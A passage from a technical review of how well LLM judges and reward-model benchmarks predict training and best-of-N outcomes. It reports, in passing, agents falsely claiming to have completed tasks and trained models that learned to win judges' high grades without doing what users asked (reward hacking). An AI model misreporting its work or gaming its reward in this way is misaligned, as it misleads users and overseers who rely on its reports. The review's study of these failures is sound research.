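Verma and colleagues report that, without the correct sequence of tool calls, all six judges, whatever their size, converge on 77–82% for hard requests. They interpret this as a limit that stronger judges can't exceed. Their detailed results vary more, and the score depends much more on which model made the tool calls than on which model judged them.

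| Model that made the calls | Lowest of six judges | Highest of six judges | Average change with a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0% | 73.3% | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 79.0% | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 81.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 81.7% | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 84.6% | +0.4 |

The scoring rule may explain these results. The prompt without the correct sequence uses full marks as the default. If a judge gives full marks every time, each $\ell_m$ is 1, and its alignment equals the average mark that the program gave the agent. Six judges that rarely find fault would therefore score about the same, and would score lower on weaker agents and harder requests because those calls contain more mistakes. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the default hides differences between judges. When they changed it to half marks, alignment rose by 4 to 6 points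 for the two weakest agents but by no more than 1 for the others.

The labels also become less certain as requests get more ambiguous, because a vague request may have several reasonable solutions but the program accepts only one sequence. Even the program's marks for tool inputs agreed with a human annotator's only 82.5% of the time, partly because it penalises optional inputs that the annotator considered harmless. The 77–82% range is therefore weak evidence of a limit on judges' reasoning.

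Seeing the correct sequence of calls helped some judges but lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues think these two judges followed the reference too closely. To test this, they gave Gemini the reference for a different request, and its alignment on medium and hard requests was the same as with the right one. They take this as proof of pure anchoring, but a judge that compared the calls with an unrelated sequence should have marked nearly everything wrong. It is more likely that having any reference made Gemini stricter, and that it made little use of the reference's content.

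### Checking an agent's work one requirement at a time

A judge can give a yes-or-no answer on a single requirement instead of an overall mark. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 such checks. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern full records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400.

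In one example, a hidden instruction tells a coding assistant to keep passwords and keys secret and not to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but mentions the rule. The judge found that the assistant had met the requirement not to reveal its hidden instructions, because it was right to refuse. The judge missed that the refusal disclosed the instruction.

The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing earns 50%.

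| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| People, against the final labels | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges do about as well as people here. Two groups labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. A further review settled the rest. The labels are reliable partly because Peng and colleagues first removed requirements that nobody could check objectively, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given.

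On research reports, judges mostly score above 85% when they check one requirement, but they average below 50% when they compare overall quality on LongJudgeBench's new set. The two scores have different chance levels and come from different reports, so the size of the gap means little. But the reports are of broadly similar length, which suggests that judges find overall comparisons hard because they must decide how much each strength and weakness should count.

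Coding records are a better test than reports of how well judges handle length. Small models that do almost as well as larger ones on reports do much worse on coding records, where the evidence may be spread over many actions, including failed attempts and later repairs. The judge must also understand what each action did, so the two tasks differ in more than length.

### Judges that can inspect the result

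An agent may claim to have updated a database when it hasn't, and a judge that reads only the record of its actions may be unable to tell. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge use tools to check. It has 155 tasks and 516 attempts at them, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For all but the web research tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions to recreate the final state of the computer, so the judge can open a file or query the database before deciding whether the agent succeeded.

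Judges with access to tools had an average F1 score of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than that of judges that only read. Much of the difficulty without tools is therefore missing evidence, which reasoning about the text cannot supply. Judges with tools still have to decide what to check, and they have much room for improvement, since a judge that accepted everything would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

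The labels for file and database tasks are among the most reliable in these benchmarks, because programs inspect the final state and people review the result. Some of the labels for web research are less reliable because they come from a majority vote of six models. To limit costs, Shi and colleagues ran only two models as judges with tools, GPT-5-mini at low effort and DeepSeek-V3.2, and stronger models would probably do better.

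### Research proposals

No program can check whether a proposed experiment is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

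At first, the researchers hardly agreed, and a preference taken from one researcher's scores matched another's 53% of the time. Counting only judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence raised this to 68%. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points between the scores and limits how often each proposal appears, which leaves 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%.

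The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. Baig and colleagues report that the other 18 all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Also, if 19 judges chose independently and without regard to quality, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's lead over the other models is therefore weak evidence that it has better research judgment. Its score did rise with more reasoning, from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it rated them separately, but both tests use the same pairs, so the two increases are not independent evidence.

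A model would likewise have to score below about 40% to be clearly worse than chance. The order of the models within this range means little, as does a drop of a few points between releases. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more credible. It is 17 points, give or take 13, if the two figures are treated as independent.

Part of that gap arises because, in the 18 pairs where both proposals answer the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answer different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

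The labels are a more serious problem, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and often disagreed because they had different expectations about whether a technique would work, which only the experiments could settle. TASTE measures whether a model can predict the confident opinions of a small group of researchers. That would be useful to someone who wants a substitute for their feedback, but a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about the research.

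A larger benchmark can reduce the sampling error. SoundnessBench, from Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), has 1,099 real research proposals, and LLM judges must decide whether their methods are sound. An accuracy near 50% on that many items has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But the labels come from reviewers' assessments, so they too are opinions about the research, and adding more proposals won't correct a mistake that the reviewers share.

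## Whether benchmark scores predict results in training and selection

A benchmark helps developers choose a judge or reward model for training or best-of-N only if higher-scoring ones produce better models or pick better answers. To check this for training, researchers use each of several reward models to train a copy of the same language model, then see whether the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced the best language models. For best-of-N, they compare the answers each reward model picks.

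They usually report a correlation, $r$, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls as the other rises. Each reward model adds one point to the calculation and may need a full training run, so many studies have only a handful. For $n$ independent points, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

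A correlation of 0.6 measured across 100 reward models has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.71. With only nine models, the interval widens to −0.11 to 0.90, which includes zero, so there may be no correlation.

### RM-Bench's comparison with RewardBench

Liu and colleagues wanted RM-Bench to predict training results better than RewardBench does. They tested this with four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and four language models trained with those reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the language models' results correlated at 0.55 with the reward models' RM-Bench scores (p = 0.07) and at 0.21 with their RewardBench scores (p = 0.51).

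If there were no relationship, a correlation at least as far from zero as RM-Bench's would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, this would happen about half the time, which is too little evidence to say whether it predicts anything. Both p-values match a calculation with 12 points, presumably four reward models in three subjects. The confidence intervals are then −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, which overlap too much to establish which benchmark predicts better. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 12 points come from only four trained models.

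Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that answers to coding questions have much the same style. This is sensible, but with so few data points, choosing a different score could change the result noticeably.

Reward models with higher hard accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions also produced language models whose scores fell less when Arena-Hard corrected for length and formatting. A test of style bias should predict this, although the evidence again comes from four reward models.

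### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to address this question. One part, the human-preference set, contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 models. The other, the correctness set, has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (explicit instructions). For each of these prompts, one of four models wrote 32 answers. The researchers generally dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly to avoid lucky guesses.

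They calculated 12 metrics, seven on the preference set and five on the correctness set.

On the preference set:

- *Accuracy* is the share of votes, ties excluded, that the reward model matches.
- *Spearman* and *Kendall correlation* compare its ranking of the 20 models with the voters' ranking.
- *Row-wise Pearson correlation* compares the models' win rates against each other.
- *Separability*, *confidence agreement* and the *Brier score* measure how confidently the reward model separates the 20 models and whether that confidence is justified.

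On the correctness set:

- *Accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the correct answer.
- *Area under the ROC curve* measures how well its scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.
- *Maximum score* is the best result it reaches in best-of-N as N rises from 1 to 32.
- *End score* is its result at N = 32.
- *Loss* is the average squared gap between the answer it picks and the best one available.

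The last three metrics can show a problem that pairwise comparisons don't show. On MBPP-Plus, many reward models made worse picks once N, the number of candidate answers, grew large, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

To find out which metrics predict the results of training, Frick and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 8,000 prompts 16 times each. For every prompt, each of nine reward models scored the answers, and its top-scoring answer was paired with a randomly chosen worse one. The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's pairs, by DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

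| Reward model used in training | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, all five tests | Trained model's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 61% | 1176 |
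| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70% | 63% | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 56% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of about 10 points either way. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, including the largest.

Accuracy on the preference set was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model. Agreement with the voters' ranking of the 20 models had almost no predictive value.

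Among the correctness tests, mathematics predicted the votes best. Based on the figures in the table, the correlation with the votes is about 0.75 for MATH, 0.49 for MMLU-Pro, 0.41 for MBPP-Plus and about 0.15 for both GPQA and IFEval. For all five tests together, it is 0.60.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models with high RewardBench scores, so this result concerns differences among the top-scoring models of 2024. It doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good models from bad ones.

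All these correlations are fragile. With nine reward models, the interval around 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95, and the highest of many correlations is probably due partly to chance. Removing Athene-RM-70B lowers the correlation for MATH from 0.75 to 0.61 and the correlation for all five tests from 0.60 to 0.33.

The preference set also had an advantage, because it consists of Chatbot Arena votes and the outcome was another round of those votes. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final scores for style, the preference set's correlations fell slightly and the correctness set's didn't change. Part of the preference set's lead therefore seems to come from style preferences shared by the two groups of voters.

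Frick and colleagues caution that their results apply to one starting model and to DPO. In their set-up, each reward model ranked a fixed collection of answers once, which resembles best-of-16. In reinforcement learning, the language model keeps producing new answers, so there are many more chances for it to produce some that the reward model overrates.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

Malik and colleagues had far more data on selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model at an early stage of its chat training, answered each question from seven tests 16 times, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The average quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. The confidence interval is about 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models are treated as independent, but many are variants that the team trained itself.

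The factuality questions were the best single predictor, and the mathematics questions strongly predicted results in mathematics and coding. The result may not hold for stronger generators. Malik and colleagues tried several, but these models already answered so many questions correctly that choosing among their answers made less difference, and results on the different tests stopped correlating even with one another.

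A judge can also agree well with reference scores and still choose badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Giving high scores to all the answers to an easy question and low scores to all the answers to a hard one can raise the overall correlation, but it doesn't help the judge choose among answers to the same question.

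Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, comparing them directly raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. Benchmarks made of response pairs, such as JudgeBench, avoid the first problem because both responses answer the same question.

### RewardBench 2 and reinforcement learning

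Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the trained model, matching data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately made poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
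| Same lineage, different data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, a reward model with a score of 50 was as useful as one with 68. A low score did predict a poor result, since the lowest-scoring reward model made the trained model much worse than it was at the start of training.

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks in best-of-N, yet they barely improved the model in PPO. They could evidently recognise good answers from Tulu, so something else must explain their failure in training. Malik and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch in lineage, although the mismatch is small, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model share a base model and differ only in their later training. The problem persisted when the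 model was allowed to move further from its starting point. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own starting model, which may contribute.

They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the top reward model. Three mismatched reward models are weak evidence for a general rule about lineage, but they do show that the model with the top benchmark score can be a poor choice for training.

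### Style tests and reasoning tests as predictors

Malik and colleagues list scores for the same 17 reward models on five benchmarks. The correlations below are calculated from those scores, with and without the three models that the researchers deliberately made poor.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N, all 17 | Best-of-N, without the 3 | PPO, all 17 | PPO, without the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
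| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 |

Across all 17 reward models, every benchmark appears to be a good predictor because it separates the deliberately broken models from the working ones, which developers rarely need help doing. Among the other 14, the correlations with PPO are negative because the mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores but poor training results. A different mix of matched and mismatched reward models would give different correlations, so the negative sign is not a general property of the benchmarks.

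RM-Bench and PPE's correctness set predicted best-of-N results about equally well. RM-Bench emphasises style and the correctness set consists largely of reasoning and knowledge questions, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer one kind of test. The original RewardBench predicted the results worst, possibly because some reward models owe part of their score to its format clues, but a comparison of 14 related reward models is not enough to confirm this.

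RM-Bench tests both style bias and error detection, so a cleaner experiment would train a language model with each of several reward models that detect errors equally well but differ in style bias, then repeat this with reward models that have equal style bias but differ in error detection. The RM-Bench, PPE and RewardBench 2 studies did not run this experiment. They also left out JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and the benchmarks with experts' marks on proofs, and they trained with reward models instead of judges that reason in writing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do, but it tests how well reward models fit personal preferences.

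### Why accuracy alone predicts poorly

Accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad, but training doesn't. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified version of reinforcement learning with one question and a fixed set of possible answers. If the model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the answers are unrelated to one another, training pushes that answer's logit (the raw score behind its probability) up or down at the rate

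$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the model's current answers.

Many reward errors do little harm in training. If an answer's reward is below average, training makes the answer less likely, so the exact figure hardly matters. A wrong reward also has little effect if the model almost never gives that answer.

Some of the reward model's mistakes even help training. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the model gives them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. Training pushes an answer up by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one. Training therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer first and can stay stuck there for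 a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the excellent answer is pushed up.

The harmful mistakes are high or moderate rewards for bad answers that the model gives often. An undeserved moderate reward can slow training even if it is too low to make the bad answer the model's most common one by the end.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy score so that it ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer's reward is still below the average for the language model in training. They tested the adjusted score with 13 reward models and four small language models. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With so few reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 could occur by chance. The experiment also used another reward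 model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, although results were similar with a different reward model and with a GPT judge.

The formula depends on $\pi$, so the same reward model can suit one language model and not another. A benchmark that doesn't use the language model being trained can't measure this difference.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a judge gives responses the same score. In the experiments with rubric-based rewards, Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet they produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings tie less often, so they distinguish between more responses during training. The gains were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With a weaker judge,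 ratings produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

### Judges with similar scores and different results

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges with nearly equal benchmark scores. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge, scored 88.5%. They differed by less than a point on two other benchmarks. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but while the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code and instruction following, the performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

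The judges' explanations differed more than their verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro compared each explanation with a reference explanation of why one response was better. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a kind reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply had bullet points. A model trained with that judge could then earn rewards just by using bullet points.

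Lai and colleagues found that counting a judge's verdict as correct only if its reasons also match a reference explanation predicts training results better than scoring the verdict alone. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that rewarding only final verdicts can make a judge's decisions on individual criteria worse. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the matches, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini.

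A judge's written reasoning doesn't remove the danger. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, used them to train other models, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. On a fixed test where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning got 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first got 85.9.

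The larger judge would score higher on the fixed test, but models trained with judges that didn't reason earned high rewards from those judges and low grades from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with reasoning judges earned high grades from both their judges and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers read one such model's answers and found that it had learned to get high grades from the judges without doing what users asked. It also won about 90% of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

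A fixed benchmark can't reveal this weakness, because its answers don't come from a model trained to get high scores from that judge. Adding a second judge gives only partial protection, since the same answers misled three judges in this experiment.

### Judges and newer models' answers

The answers a judge has to assess change as models improve, even when no model is trained against that judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tested how this change affects trained judges. The researchers sorted answer-generating models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They then used three methods to train judges from three open models on pairs of answers from one group or the other.

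All nine judges trained on the weaker models' mathematics answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, losing between 0.9 and 6.2 points of swapped-order accuracy. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the stronger models' mistakes being harder to find may explain part of the drop but not all of it. Judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on the older answers.

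A trained judge's score on JudgeBench, whose responses come from GPT-4o, may therefore overstate how well it judges the models of 2026. Retraining on newer answers helps, and continuing to train an existing judge balanced performance on old and new answers better than training on only old or only new answers. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions that were not in their training data, so new answers to familiar questions are an easier test than most judges will face in use.
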